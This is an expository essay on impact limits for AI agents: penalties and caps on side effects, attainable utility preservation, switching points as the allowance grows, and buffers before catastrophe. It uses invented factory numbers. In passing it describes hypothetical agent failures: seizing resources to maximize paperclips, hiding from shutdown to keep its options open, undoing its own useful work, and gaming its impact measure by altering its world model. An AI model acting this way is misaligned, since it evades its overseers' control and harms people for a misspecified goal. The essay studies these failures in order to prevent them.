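# How much benefit is lost when an AI agent's impact on the world is limited, and how large the limit should be

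## What it means to limit an agent's impact, and what the limit can cost

An impact limit is a rule that restricts how much an AI agent may change the world while it carries out a task. An agent here is any program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, from a cleaning robot to software that manages an inbox. Impact limits appeal to designers who doubt that they can write down everything they want. Instead of listing every harm to avoid, they can tell the agent to do the task and otherwise leave things roughly as they were. But useful work changes the world too, so a limit that prevents harm can also prevent the work.

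*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) starts with an AI whose goal is to make paperclips. A weak system would improve industrial production, as its owners intended. A very powerful one could take control of the Earth's resources, use them to make paperclips, and launch missions to do the same on other planets. This would count as success because the goal mentions only paperclips. Similarly, an AI whose goal is to filter spam from an account could succeed by shutting down the internet, and one whose goal is to cure a patient's cancer could succeed by killing her and destroying every cell in her body.

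The danger comes from what the goal leaves out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. A goal that covers one aspect of the environment implies indifference to the rest, so the agent will accept a major disruption elsewhere for a tiny advantage on the task. The designers can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot could still damage the electrical sockets or the walls. The paper also gives a reason to expect side effects (changes the agent causes that its task did not call for) to be bad on average. The existing state of things may reflect what people prefer, and a disturbance moves the world away from it.

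Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain why designers easily make this kind of omission. They split the reward an agent should have into a part about the task and a part about how to behave in the environment whatever the task is. Designers build the agent for the task, so they can anticipate most of what belongs in the first part, but the second has to cover everything else that might happen. A penalty on large changes is a rough substitute for the second part.

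### Baseline, deviation and prediction

An impact measure is a rule that gives each plan or action a number for how much it changes the world. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, divides building one into choosing a baseline (the course of events that change is measured against), measuring the deviation from it, and predicting what an action will do.

The obvious baseline for an agent's impact is the state of the world when the agent started, but using it can make the agent prevent changes that other people would cause. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates this in a toy sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent takes the dish off the belt because the customer eating it would be an irreversible change, and the penalty applies whoever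 causes the change.

The baseline can instead be a world in which the agent never acted. Armstrong and Levinstein use a version in which the AI never turned on, and they make that a real possibility by sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. With this baseline, the agent has no reason to interfere with the sushi, but it does have a reason to undo its own work. In another toy world by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counts as impact for as long as it stays intact. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

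Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) avoid this problem in *Conservative Agency* by comparing, at each step, the world if the agent takes an action with the world if it does nothing for that step. The agent is penalized only once for each change and gains nothing by reversing it. But Lindner and colleagues point out that doing nothing is a poor default for an agent driving a car on a highway. They also describe an agent that opens the front door on its way to the shops. Under the step-by-step baseline, it gains nothing by closing the door behind it, even though wind through the open door may knock over a vase inside. They say that no baseline proposed so far discourages harmful undoing while still allowing useful undoing.

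Measuring deviation is a separate problem, because every action eventually has some physical effect on everything. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest describing the world by millions or even billions of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and counting as impact any shift in their probabilities that depends on whether the AI is on. The choice of variables matters a great deal. Naiff and Goel relay a thought experiment in which an AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will disturb the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial in comparison. A workable measure therefore has to contain some information about what people care about, which the designers had hoped not to have to specify. Naiff and Goel still expect this to be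 easier than specifying values in full, because people who strongly disagree about whether an invasion is good will agree that it is a large event.

Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. He gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice partly for that reason, and Alice wins. They would not call this high impact, because many minor effects could have swung the result, so their measures compare what the AI could have forecast. However, the forecasts come from the agent's own model of the world, and Naiff and Goel warn that an agent could lower its measured impact by changing that model without changing its behaviour. They found little research on this problem.

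### A worked measure

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the measure that Turner and colleagues propose, counts how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. The designer supplies these auxiliary goals, which can be random and need have nothing to do with the task. For auxiliary goal i, write Qᵢ(s, a) for the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that the agent could collect on that goal by taking action a in state s and pursuing goal i as well as possible from then on. Qᵢ(s, no-op) is the same quantity when the agent does nothing for one step. Then

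PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op) |

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, no-op)

and the agent receives, in place of the plain task reward r(s, a),

r(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

where λ, the penalty weight, sets how much the penalty counts.

In an invented example, an agent has two auxiliary goals, keeping a vase upright and reaching the window, each worth 10 to it if it waits. Walking straight through the vase lowers the first value to 0 and raises the second to 11, because the agent is now closer to the window. The penalty is 10 + 1 = 11 and the scale is 20. At λ = 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the step reduces the agent's reward by about 0.37.

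The formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, partly to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. If people are about to switch the agent off, hiding from them improves its prospects on nearly every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. More broadly, AUP assumes that goals overlap. Breaking a vase, for example, hinders every goal that involves vases. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will therefore often preserve its ability to pursue the goal its designers meant to specify. In small simulated worlds, AUP agents largely did so.

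Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, measures the average loss, compared with the baseline, in how easily the agent could bring about each possible state of the world. Breaking a hundred vases therefore receives a larger penalty than breaking one, whereas a simpler test of whether the agent can return to the baseline gives both the same penalty.

### Cap and price

Once designers can measure impact, they still have to decide how much to allow. They set this with a number R, the impact allowance, and a larger R permits more impact. R can work as a cap, so that the agent picks the highest-scoring plan whose impact is at most R. A plan's score is its value under the goal the designers wrote down. Amodei and colleagues suggested something like this when they proposed giving an agent a limited "budget" of impact. R can instead set the size of a penalty. The agent then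 subtracts impact divided by R from each plan's score and picks the plan with the highest result. This puts no fixed limit on total impact, but each extra unit must add more than 1/R to the score.

Two examples from Krakovna and colleagues show the difference between capping impact and penalizing it. One agent can save a little time by walking through a vase, and another has to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Suppose, for illustration, that each breakage has an impact of 2, that the shortcut adds 0.05 to the score and that the omelette adds 1. A cap below 2 forbids both breakages, and a cap of 2 or more permits both. If the penalty is instead the impact divided by R, with R = 4, each agent loses 2/4 = 0.5 for a breakage. That is more than the shortcut adds but less than the omelette adds, so the first agent walks round the vase and the second breaks the eggs.

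Within a single task, a penalty and a cap are more alike than this suggests. Lindner and colleagues note that the penalty weight acts as a Lagrange multiplier, the number that makes an optimisation problem with a penalty give the same answer as one with a hard constraint. A penalty weight of 4 gives the same behaviour as a cap of at least 2 in the kitchen, and as a cap below 2 in the room with the vase. The advantage of the penalty is that one setting can work in both rooms.

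If an agent is only penalized for its impact, a big enough gain in score will outweigh the penalty for any amount of impact. Armstrong and Levinstein address this problem by capping the score at a level the agent can come close to fairly easily, while leaving the penalty unbounded.

Most of the literature uses a penalty weight equal to 1/R instead of R. Turner and colleagues call this weight λ, as do Lindner and colleagues. Armstrong and Levinstein call it μ, as do Naiff and Goel, and Krakovna and colleagues call it β.

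| Form | What the agent maximises | Conversion | Setting equal to a price of R = 4 | A larger value permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R as a cap | score, among plans with impact ≤ R | depends on the task | depends on the task | more |
| R as a price | score − impact / R | R = 1/λ = 1/μ | 4 | more |
| λ | score − λ × impact | λ = 1/R | 0.25 | less |
| μ | score − μ × impact | μ = 1/R | 0.25 | less |

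The letter R means different things in the original papers. In Armstrong and Levinstein's formula, U = u − μR, u is the score and R is the penalty itself, so a large R means that the agent has changed the world a lot, not that it is allowed to. Turner and colleagues use R for the reward function, and Krakovna and colleagues use it for reachability.

### Lost score and lost benefit

The most easily observed drawback of a tight limit is a lower score on the agent's task. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a set of simulated worlds for studying side effects, reports that penalizing impact during training almost always reduced the agent's performance on its task. But the score measures only what the designers specified. The true benefit is what a plan is worth to the people the agent works for, and a limit can lower one while raising the other.

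If the written goal captured everything those people cared about, the score would equal the true benefit, and a limit on impact could never help. The only reason for a limit is that the goal might be wrong. Turner and colleagues make the same point when they loosely interpret λ as the designer's belief about how far the reward might be misspecified.

Their experiments track both the agent's score and its true benefit. The agent observes a reward of 1 for completing its task. If it causes the side effect, the experimenters deduct 2 from the true benefit, but the agent doesn't observe the deduction. An agent that completes the task and causes the side effect therefore has a score of 1 and a true benefit of −1. A limit so tight that the agent stands still would lower the score by 1 and raise the true benefit by 1, bringing both to 0. A looser limit, under which the agent completes the task by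 a harmless route, would be better still, with a score and a true benefit of 1.

Limiting an agent's impact can also prevent benefits without lowering the agent's score, so the score alone can't show how much benefit was lost. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and discovers a way to sequester carbon dioxide at no cost. Its goal gives no reward for doing this and its impact penalty discourages it, so the agent doesn't do it.

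The same plant shows a loss that no choice of the allowance R can fix, because the fault is in the impact measure. The agent is rewarded for the rate of production and penalized for the mass of waste it releases. If one reaction gives off a lot of harmless oxygen and another gives off a smaller mass of something toxic, the penalty pushes the agent towards the toxic one. Under a very tight limit the plant does not run, and under a looser one it may run on the toxic reaction.

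Naiff and Goel compare the choice between value and impact to an investor's choice between return and risk, and suggest that an agent should keep to the efficient frontier, the plans that offer the most value for their level of impact. The comparison is useful, but the value an agent can calculate is score, not true benefit. Under a cap, score can only rise or stay level as R grows, because a looser cap takes no plan away from the agent, but true benefit may fall. With R close to zero, the agent does almost nothing and nobody benefits. With R very large, the limit has no effect, and the agent carries out whatever plan the written goal ranks highest, even if that plan covers the Earth in paperclip factories. If the impact measure is any good, true benefit is higher somewhere in between, though the useful range may be narrow and hard to find safely.

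## How the agent's best plan changes as the allowance grows

To find that range, we first need to know which plan the agent chooses at each value of R and how much score it gains as R rises. Alex Turner, first author on *Conservative Agency*, works through this problem in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (TurnTrout, 2020), an essay he posted under his online name. His example is a person with four free hours and three possible jobs. Mowing a lawn takes one hour and pays $20, tending a garden takes one hour and pays $15, and a newspaper route takes all four hours and pays $45.

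The garden is a dominated plan, meaning that another plan beats it on score (here, pay) without having more impact (here, time). The choice between the other two depends on what the person's time is worth. The route pays 45/4 = $11.25 an hour, but mowing is still the better choice when an hour is worth that much or slightly less. At exactly $11.25 an hour, the route earns $45 for $45 worth of time, a net gain of zero. Mowing earns $20 for $11.25 worth of time, a net gain of $8.75. Even the garden has a net gain of $3.75.

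The route should be compared with mowing, which the person could do instead, rather than with doing nothing. It pays $25 more than mowing and takes three more hours, so it is the better job only if an hour is worth less than 25/3, or about $8.33, to the person. This is the route's marginal return, the extra pay for each extra hour. Its average return, all of the pay divided by all of the time, is $11.25 an hour. An agent penalized in proportion to its impact chooses in the same way. If time is impact and pay is score, R is the number of hours the person will give up for a dollar. Mowing becomes worthwhile at R = 1/20, and the route replaces it at R = 3/25, not at 4/45, where the route only breaks even with doing nothing.

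### Six plans under a cap and a price

In this example, an agent runs a paperclip factory and has six possible plans, with invented numbers for impact and score. It can do nothing, retune the machines (Plan A), rebuild the production line (Plan B), or open a second factory (Plan C). In Plan D, it starts the same rebuild as in Plan B but abandons it shortly before the end, after most of the disruption but before most of the benefit. The last plan is to turn everything within reach into paperclips, which is a catastrophe but has the highest score.

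| Plan | Impact | Score | Best under a cap when R is | Best under a price when R is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | below 1 | below 2.5 |
| A | 1 | 0.4 | 1 to 1.8 | 2.5 to 5 |
| D | 1.8 | 0.45 | 1.8 to 2 | never |
| B | 2 | 0.6 | 2 to 4 | 5 to 20 |
| C | 4 | 0.7 | 4 to 40 | 20 to 120 |
| Catastrophe | 40 | 1.0 | 40 or more | above 120 |

Plan C has the highest score of any plan the designers would accept. A cap of 1 lets the agent choose A and keeps 57% of C's score (0.4/0.7). A cap of 2 keeps 86%, and a cap of 4 keeps 100%. Raising the cap from 4 to 39 changes nothing, and at 40 the agent chooses the catastrophe. A fairly tight cap therefore sacrifices little benefit in this example. Halving the cap from 4 to 2 loses 14% of C's score, though halving it again loses another 29%.

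Under a price, the agent switches to A at R = 2.5, to B at 5, to C at 20 and to the catastrophe at 120. It never chooses D. The catastrophe's R is larger than under the cap, but this does not make the price safer, because R is an amount of impact under a cap and an amount of impact per unit of score under a price. The safety margin depends on how many times larger the catastrophe's R is than the R of a satisfactory plan.

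### When one plan overtakes another

The switching points under a price follow from a short calculation. Write I for impact and u for score. Suppose the agent currently prefers plan a, and plan b has a higher score and at least as much impact. Plan b is better when

u(b) − I(b)/R > u(a) − I(a)/R

Collecting the scores on one side and the impacts on the other gives

u(b) − u(a) > (I(b) − I(a)) / R

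R and the extra score are both positive, so the agent can multiply by R and divide by the extra score without reversing the inequality:

R > (I(b) − I(a)) / (u(b) − u(a))

The agent switches to a higher-impact plan when R exceeds the extra impact divided by the extra score. TurnTrout calls this the scaled domination criterion. This ratio is the reciprocal of the marginal return, so if a plan adds 0.2 to the score for each extra unit of impact, the agent switches to it once R exceeds 5.

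Applying the rule repeatedly gives the whole sequence of plans. Compared with doing nothing, A becomes better at R = 2.5, B at 3.3, D at 4, C at 5.7 and the catastrophe at 40, so the agent switches to A first. Compared with A, B becomes better at 5, C at 10, D at 16 and the catastrophe at 65, so B is next. This rules out D, because B has a higher score and beats D at every R above 1.3. Compared with B, C becomes better at 20 and the catastrophe at 95, so C follows. The catastrophe replaces C at 120. The agent never returns to a dropped plan as R grows.

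The catastrophe's impact and score stayed the same, but the R at which it would become the agent's best plan rose from 40 to 65, then to 95 and 120, as the agent found better alternatives. TurnTrout calls the theorem for this "Deals get worse over time".

Suppose the agent's current plan is a, plan c scores higher than plan b, and b would replace a at a smaller allowance R than c would. By the theorem, c then replaces b at a larger R than the one at which it would have replaced a.

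To see why, split the move from a to c into two legs, a to b and b to c. Each leg uses some extra impact. (Plan c must have more impact than b, because with a higher score and no more impact it would have overtaken a first.) The return on the whole move is then an average of the returns on the two legs, weighted by the share w of the extra impact that the first leg uses:

return(a to c) = w × return(a to b) + (1 − w) × return(b to c)

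Since b overtakes a first, the return on the leg from a to b is higher than the return on the whole move from a to c. The return on the whole move is an average of the returns on the two legs, so the return on the leg from b to c must be lower than that average. A lower return means a larger R. In the jobs example, the route's $11.25 an hour is the average of one hour at $20 and three hours at $8.33.

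Having good plans available can therefore raise the value of R at which the catastrophe becomes the agent's best plan. If C scored 0.9 instead of 0.7, that value would be 36/0.1 = 360. Without C, the catastrophe would replace B as the best plan at R = 95.

Designers can also use the switching rule without listing every plan, which would be infeasible for most agents. The catastrophe cannot be the best plan while any other plan beats it, so a designer who knows only about B can compare B with the catastrophe and conclude that the catastrophe will not become the best plan before R = 95.

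Guaranteeing that the agent will choose a particular good plan early is harder. Suppose C had a near copy with slightly less impact and a score lower by one ten-millionth. The agent would choose the copy first, and it might not switch to C until R was enormous, because the gain is so small. TurnTrout calculates that if a computer stores scores as ordinary 32-bit numbers, the general bound on the R at which the agent chooses a plan can be ten million times the plan's impact. The delay does little harm, because the copy is almost as good. So designers need to ask when the agent will choose some satisfactory plan, rather than a particular one.

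### Where the diminishing returns come from

A graph shows why the agent never chooses D when impact is penalised. Plot each plan as a point, with impact on the horizontal axis and score on the vertical axis. If the penalty is 1/R per unit of impact, the agent is indifferent between all points on a line with slope 1/R, because the extra score exactly offsets the penalty for the extra impact. Higher lines are better, so the agent chooses the last point that the line touches as it slides upwards. When R is small, the line is steep and the last point is at the far left, where the agent does nothing. As R grows, the line flattens and the last point moves to the right.

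The line can stop only at corners of the upper concave envelope, which has the shape of a string stretched tight over the top of the points. In the factory example, the string runs from doing nothing, through A, B and C, to the catastrophe, and its segments have slopes of 0.4, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.0083. It passes over D at a height of 0.56, while D's score is 0.45.

As the penalty per unit of impact falls, each new plan the agent chooses adds less score per unit of impact than the one before. This does not mean that the available plans have diminishing returns, because the agent skips any plan that would break the pattern.

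Under a cap, the agent does not skip them. Raising the cap from 1 to 1.8 moves the agent from A to D and adds 0.05 to the score, or about 0.06 per unit of impact. Raising it from 1.8 to 2 moves the agent from D to B and adds 0.15, or 0.75 per unit, which is twelve times the earlier rate. Designers who loosened the cap in small steps and stopped when the returns shrank could end up with an abandoned rebuild. Any project that pays off mainly when it is finished can produce this pattern.

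Designers can also use the best plan under a penalty to calculate an upper limit on the scores of plans they are missing. If B is the best plan at R = 10, no other plan can add more than 1/10 to the score for each unit of impact beyond B's. B scores 0.6 with an impact of 2, so a plan with an impact of 4 can score at most 0.6 + 2/10 = 0.8. Bingham (2026), in *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition*, uses the same reasoning to study which medical tests to order on a limited budget. Penalizing the cost of tests gives an upper limit on how much any policy within the budget could learn about the patient. But the calculation requires the true optimum under the penalty, which Bingham could find for small problems but not for a dataset of about 200,000 hospital admissions.

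### What a price can miss

Operations researchers studied the relation between prices and caps long before anyone applied it to AI. Everett's 1963 article, *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, extended prices on resources to arbitrary functions and arbitrary sets of options. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966) restate its main theorem in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*. In terms of impact, a plan that is best under some price is also best under a cap equal to its own impact. Any plan with a higher score and no more impact would also have beaten it under the price. TurnTrout proves the same relation for impact limits and adds that the plans appear in the same order.

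However, not every cap has an equivalent price. D, for example, is the best plan under a cap of 1.9, but no price leads the agent to choose it. Everett's article describes the method as "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is a true one, but the method does not always find one. Brooks and Geoffrion warn that for many practical problems no suitable prices exist. The equivalence between penalties and constraints that Lindner and colleagues describe therefore holds only for some caps.

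Missing D does little harm, but sometimes people want the plan that is missed. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with some of both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies two groups of clients. But if that site has less ore overall, every fixed weighting of the two minerals may favour one of the single-mineral sites.

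*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives an example in which marginal returns rise throughout the range. The problem is to minimise a loss, cos x, while limiting sin x, for x between 0 and π/2. If sin x is treated as impact and the reduction in loss as score, half of the maximum impact brings only about 13% of the maximum score. A cap of 0.5 on impact makes that intermediate point the best choice. No penalty weight can do this, because zero impact is best when the weight is above 1 and maximum impact is best when it is below 1.

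This matters for safety if the skipped plans are the moderate ones. In a comment on TurnTrout's essay, Donald Hobson imagined a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a score of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would probably involve taking over the universe. He argued that capping impact was better than penalizing it because a cap would rule this plan out. The same problem can arise with smaller numbers. If the catastrophe in the factory had a score of 20 instead of 1, the agent would switch from doing nothing to causing the catastrophe at R = 40/20 = 2, before A became worthwhile. It would never choose A, B or C at any value of R.

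TurnTrout replied that scores in the analysis lie between 0 and 1, which answers Hobson's example. If doing nothing has zero impact and zero score, a catastrophe with an impact of 40 and a score of at most 1 cannot be the agent's best plan while R is below 40. But this answer depends on the designers bounding the score, as Armstrong and Levinstein proposed. A cap on impact below 40 would exclude the catastrophe however high its score was.

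A penalty on impact is also sensitive to the units of the score. Suppose an engineer changes the factory's scores from a scale of 0 to 1 to a scale of 0 to 100 and leaves R at 20. Every switching point becomes a hundred times smaller, so the catastrophe becomes the best plan at R = 1.2. Because R is well above that, the agent chooses the catastrophe. Under a cap, the change would make no difference, because the same permitted plan would still have the highest score. Under either method, changing the units of impact without changing R would alter the limit.

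Ramirez and colleagues make a related complaint about penalties in training neural networks. A penalty weight has no meaning on its own and rarely transfers from one problem to another, so engineers find it by trial and error. In one of their experiments, which required at least half of a network's parameters to be zero, searching for a suitable penalty weight took seven complete training runs. A method designed for constraints can solve the same problem in one run. It still uses a penalty weight, but raises it during training when the network violates the constraint and lowers it when the network more than satisfies the constraint.

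Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a penalty makes it easier to relax a requirement without anyone noticing. Raising a cap visibly changes what the system may do, while lowering a penalty weight can have the same effect but look like routine tuning. They accept that penalties suit soft preferences, and much of what an impact limit protects, such as a vase, may be of that kind. Their argument favours a cap for plans the designers would never accept. TurnTrout mentions "good theoretical reasons" for avoiding caps but does not give them in the reply to Hobson.

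### Caps on average impact

So far, each plan has had a fixed impact and the cap has applied every time the agent acts. Engineers often use a weaker kind of cap, which limits the average impact over many runs and lets the agent choose between plans at random. An agent that does A in one run out of five and B in the other four has an average impact of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8 and an average score of 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.56. This is higher than the score of D, which has the same impact but scores 0.45.

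By randomising between two corner plans, the agent can reach any point on the line between them. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) notes that the plans selected by linear weights are then enough to construct every undominated policy (a policy is a rule for choosing actions in each situation, possibly at random). Brooks and Geoffrion had already observed that, under a single cap, the agent needs to mix at most two plans.

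The same pattern appears in problems where sensors share a limited communication channel. *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) proves that a random mixture of at most two deterministic policies is always enough to achieve the best performance. In a computed example from *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026), the transmission budget of 0.5 falls between the levels that deterministic policies would use, so the best policy has to randomise.

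With an average cap, diminishing returns are guaranteed. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove this for agents that act over many steps and have limits on their expected total costs. Write V(R) for the best average score under an average cap of R. Take any two caps, R₁ and R₂, and suppose the agent tosses a biased coin before it starts. With probability p it follows the best policy for R₁, and otherwise it follows the best policy for R₂. Its average impact is at most pR₁ + (1 − p)R₂, and its average score is pV(R₁) + (1 − p)V(R₂). The best policy for the intermediate cap must do at least as well, so

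V(pR₁ + (1 − p)R₂) ≥ pV(R₁) + (1 − p)V(R₂)

This is the definition of a concave function, one whose slope never increases. The agent does not have to toss the coin at the start, because a single policy that randomises as it goes can visit the same states and take the same actions with the same overall frequencies. Paternain and colleagues use this fact in their result, which applies when rewards are bounded and some policy stays strictly below the limit. Doing nothing would usually be such a policy if the cap on impact is positive. The impact also has to add up over time, as it does when TurnTrout defines it as the total discounted penalty over a policy.

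The result also bounds how much score the agent can lose under a tighter cap. If doing nothing has a score of zero and no impact, halving a cap on average impact lowers the best achievable score by at most half, because the agent can follow its old policy half the time and do nothing the rest of the time. This doesn't hold for a cap on the impact of every run. If an agent's only useful plan has an impact of 4, halving that cap from 4 to 2 reduces its score to zero.

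Average caps also restore the link between caps and prices. Paternain and colleagues show that varying the cap and varying the penalty weight trace the same set of trade-offs. Bingham proves, for a problem with finitely many states, that the slope of the best score against the cap equals the penalty weight, which is 1/R for a price of R. At an average cap of 3 in the factory example, the agent chooses B and C with equal probability, and each extra unit of cap adds 0.05 to the score. This corresponds to a price of R = 1/0.05 = 20, the price at which B and C tie. At an average cap of 2, the agent chooses B with certainty, and any price from 5 to 20 gives the same result.

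For plans fixed in advance, Bingham also gives an upper bound on how much score the agent can gain from averaging, compared with a cap on every run. The bound is the rise in score along the segment of the string that contains the cap. At a cap of 1.8, that segment runs from A to B, so the gain is at most 0.2. The actual gain is 0.56 − 0.45 = 0.11.

An average cap becomes dangerous when one end of the segment is a catastrophe. Suppose the designers set an average cap of 10 because it is far below the catastrophe's impact of 40. The agent gets its highest average score by choosing C five times in six and the catastrophe once in six. Its average impact is then 5/6 × 4 + 1/6 × 40 = 10, equal to the cap, and its average score is 0.75. If the cap of 10 applied to every run, the agent would choose C each time, with a score of 0.7 and no chance of catastrophe. The average cap therefore adds a one-in-six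 chance of catastrophe in exchange for an extra 0.05 on a goal the designers already suspect is wrong.

Lowering the average cap makes the catastrophe less likely, but doesn't rule it out until the cap reaches 4. At an average cap of 5, the best policy still chooses the catastrophe about once in 36 runs. The string has a slope of 1/120 from C to the catastrophe, so every average cap between 4 and 40 corresponds to R = 120, at which the agent is indifferent between them. If R were even slightly below 120, the agent would always choose C.

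Averaging over different tasks can have the same effect without any deliberate gamble. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation" in language models. They use a model to score each response for harm, and unsafe responses get positive scores. If one response scores −10 and another scores 5, the average of −2.5 meets a limit of zero, although the second response is unsafe. In one experiment, the initial language model's average was already within the limit, but nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with the average limit did not make it safer.

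Their alternative counts only the amount by which each response exceeds the limit, so an exceptionally safe response cannot offset an unsafe one. Training with this rule produced fewer unsafe responses, though Peng and colleagues say that finding a model that gives none is notoriously hard. Impact, unlike a harm score, cannot be negative, but low-impact runs can still make room for a catastrophe under an average cap, as five runs of C do in the factory. If the designers count only impact above 10 in each run, and allow none, those five runs no longer make room for a catastrophe. The agent then chooses C every time, and the designers give up the guarantee of diminishing returns that came with averaging.

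## Choosing an allowance that permits useful work before a catastrophe

Designers who don't know the right allowance can look for it by trial. They start with a limit so tight that the agent does nothing, loosen it a little, run the agent, and stop as soon as it does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein call this the most obvious option and then argue against it. Nobody knows the correct penalty weight or, therefore, how fast to reduce it. The range in which the agent is both useful and safe could be very narrow, so the designers might spend a million steps in the range where the agent does nothing and then skip from there to the dangerous range in a single step.

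A careless choice of steps can produce this jump even when the useful range is wide. Suppose the impact measure gave each of the six plans in the paperclip factory a hundred times as much impact. The agent would switch from doing nothing to Plan A, retuning the machines, when the penalty weight λ fell below 0.004, and to the catastrophe when λ fell below about 0.00008. If designers start at λ = 1 and subtract 0.01 each time, the agent will do nothing for 99 steps. The hundredth step takes λ from 0.01 to 0, which removes the penalty, and the agent causes the catastrophe. If they had halved λ each time instead, the agent would have chosen Plan A after eight steps.

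The two switching points in this example are far apart, differing by a factor of 48. Whether designers can loosen a limit safely depends on this factor and on how much they multiply the allowance at each step.

### The buffer

TurnTrout turns this factor into a safety condition. Let Rₛ be an allowance by which the agent has begun to choose satisfactory plans, meaning plans that do the job well enough for the designers' purposes. Let R꜀ be an allowance below which no catastrophic plan can be the agent's best. The agent has a buffer of α if

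R꜀ / Rₛ ≥ 1 + α

With α = 1, for example, the designers can double the allowance from Rₛ without reaching a catastrophe.

If scores lie between 0 and 1, TurnTrout's theorem gives a cautious estimate of this ratio from four numbers: the lowest impact any catastrophe could have, the highest impact of any satisfactory plan (ignoring dominated plans), and the lowest and highest satisfactory scores. In the factory, the catastrophe has an impact of 40. If A, B, C and the abandoned rebuild D all count as satisfactory, their highest impact is 4 and their scores range from 0.4 to 0.7.

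The estimate of Rₛ comes from comparing the best satisfactory plan with any plan that scores too low to be satisfactory. The satisfactory plan scores at least 0.3 more and has at most 4 units of extra impact. By the switching rule, the agent will prefer the satisfactory plan once R exceeds

Rₛ = 4 / (0.7 − 0.4) = 13.3

A catastrophe with an impact of at least 40 cannot beat doing nothing until R reaches 40. The ratio is 40/13.3 = 3, so α = 2.

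A catastrophe must also outscore the satisfactory plans, and this comparison gives a better estimate. Compared with a satisfactory plan, a catastrophe has at least 40 − 4 = 36 more units of impact and adds at most 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 to the score. It cannot outscore the satisfactory plan until R reaches 36/0.6 = 60, so the ratio rises to 60/13.3 = 4.5. TurnTrout uses the same figures in an example and calls the result "4.5-buffering", but α is 3.5 by the essay's own definition.

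With I for impact and u for score, the two conditions are

simple: (I꜀ / Iₛ) × (u_top − u_bottom) ≥ 1 + α

refined: ((I꜀ − Iₛ) / Iₛ) × (u_top − u_bottom) / (1 − u_bottom) ≥ 1 + α

where I꜀ is the lowest catastrophic impact, Iₛ is the highest satisfactory impact, and u_top and u_bottom are the ends of the satisfactory range.

The actual ratio in the factory is 120/2.5 = 48, far higher than either estimate. The estimates are lower because they allow for plans that might exist but don't, such as a harmless plan that scores just under 0.4.

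Designers can sometimes improve the estimate by lowering the top of the satisfactory range. Suppose they lower it to a score of 0.6, which excludes C, the second factory. The highest satisfactory impact falls from 4 to 2, while the range of scores narrows only from 0.3 to 0.2. Rₛ falls to 2/0.2 = 10, R꜀ rises to 38/0.6 = 63.3, and the ratio becomes 6.3 instead of 4.5. This is possible because of diminishing returns, since C has twice the impact of B but scores only a sixth higher.

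Setting a cap requires less information than setting a penalty on impact. If every catastrophe has an impact of at least 40 and every satisfactory plan has an impact of at most 4, any cap from 4 to just below 40 permits satisfactory work and excludes the catastrophes. The workable caps are therefore guaranteed to span a factor of 10, compared with 4.5 for penalties. The guarantee is always better for a cap. Its ratio is I꜀/Iₛ, while the ratio for a penalty is at most I꜀/Iₛ − 1, because the fraction made up of scores in the refined condition can't exceed 1.

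TurnTrout nevertheless concentrates on penalties for impact, partly because they tend to leave a wider gap between the first satisfactory plan and a catastrophe. In the factory, the two are a factor of 48 apart under a penalty and a factor of 40 apart under a cap. But the designers can only count on the wider gap if they know a good deal about the plans available to the agent. Without that knowledge, the cap is easier to justify.

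### When the guarantee fails

The theorem requires scores between 0 and 1, which was also TurnTrout's answer to Donald Hobson's example of a plan with an enormous score. But bounding the score helps only if ordinary plans score a reasonable fraction of the maximum. Suppose the factory's designers assign a score of 1 to the number of paperclips an entire planet could produce, so A, B and C score 0.04, 0.06 and 0.07. The agent then switches to A at R = 25 and to the catastrophe at R = 40.6, without ever choosing B or C. The buffer shrinks from a factor of 48 to a factor of 1.6, whereas under a cap it is still a factor of 40.

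The simple condition correctly gives no guarantee here, because the satisfactory scores now span only 0.03 and the ratio is 10 × 0.03 = 0.3. Armstrong and Levinstein's easily reached bound on the score would avoid the problem, because the designers would instead set a score of 1 near a full order book.

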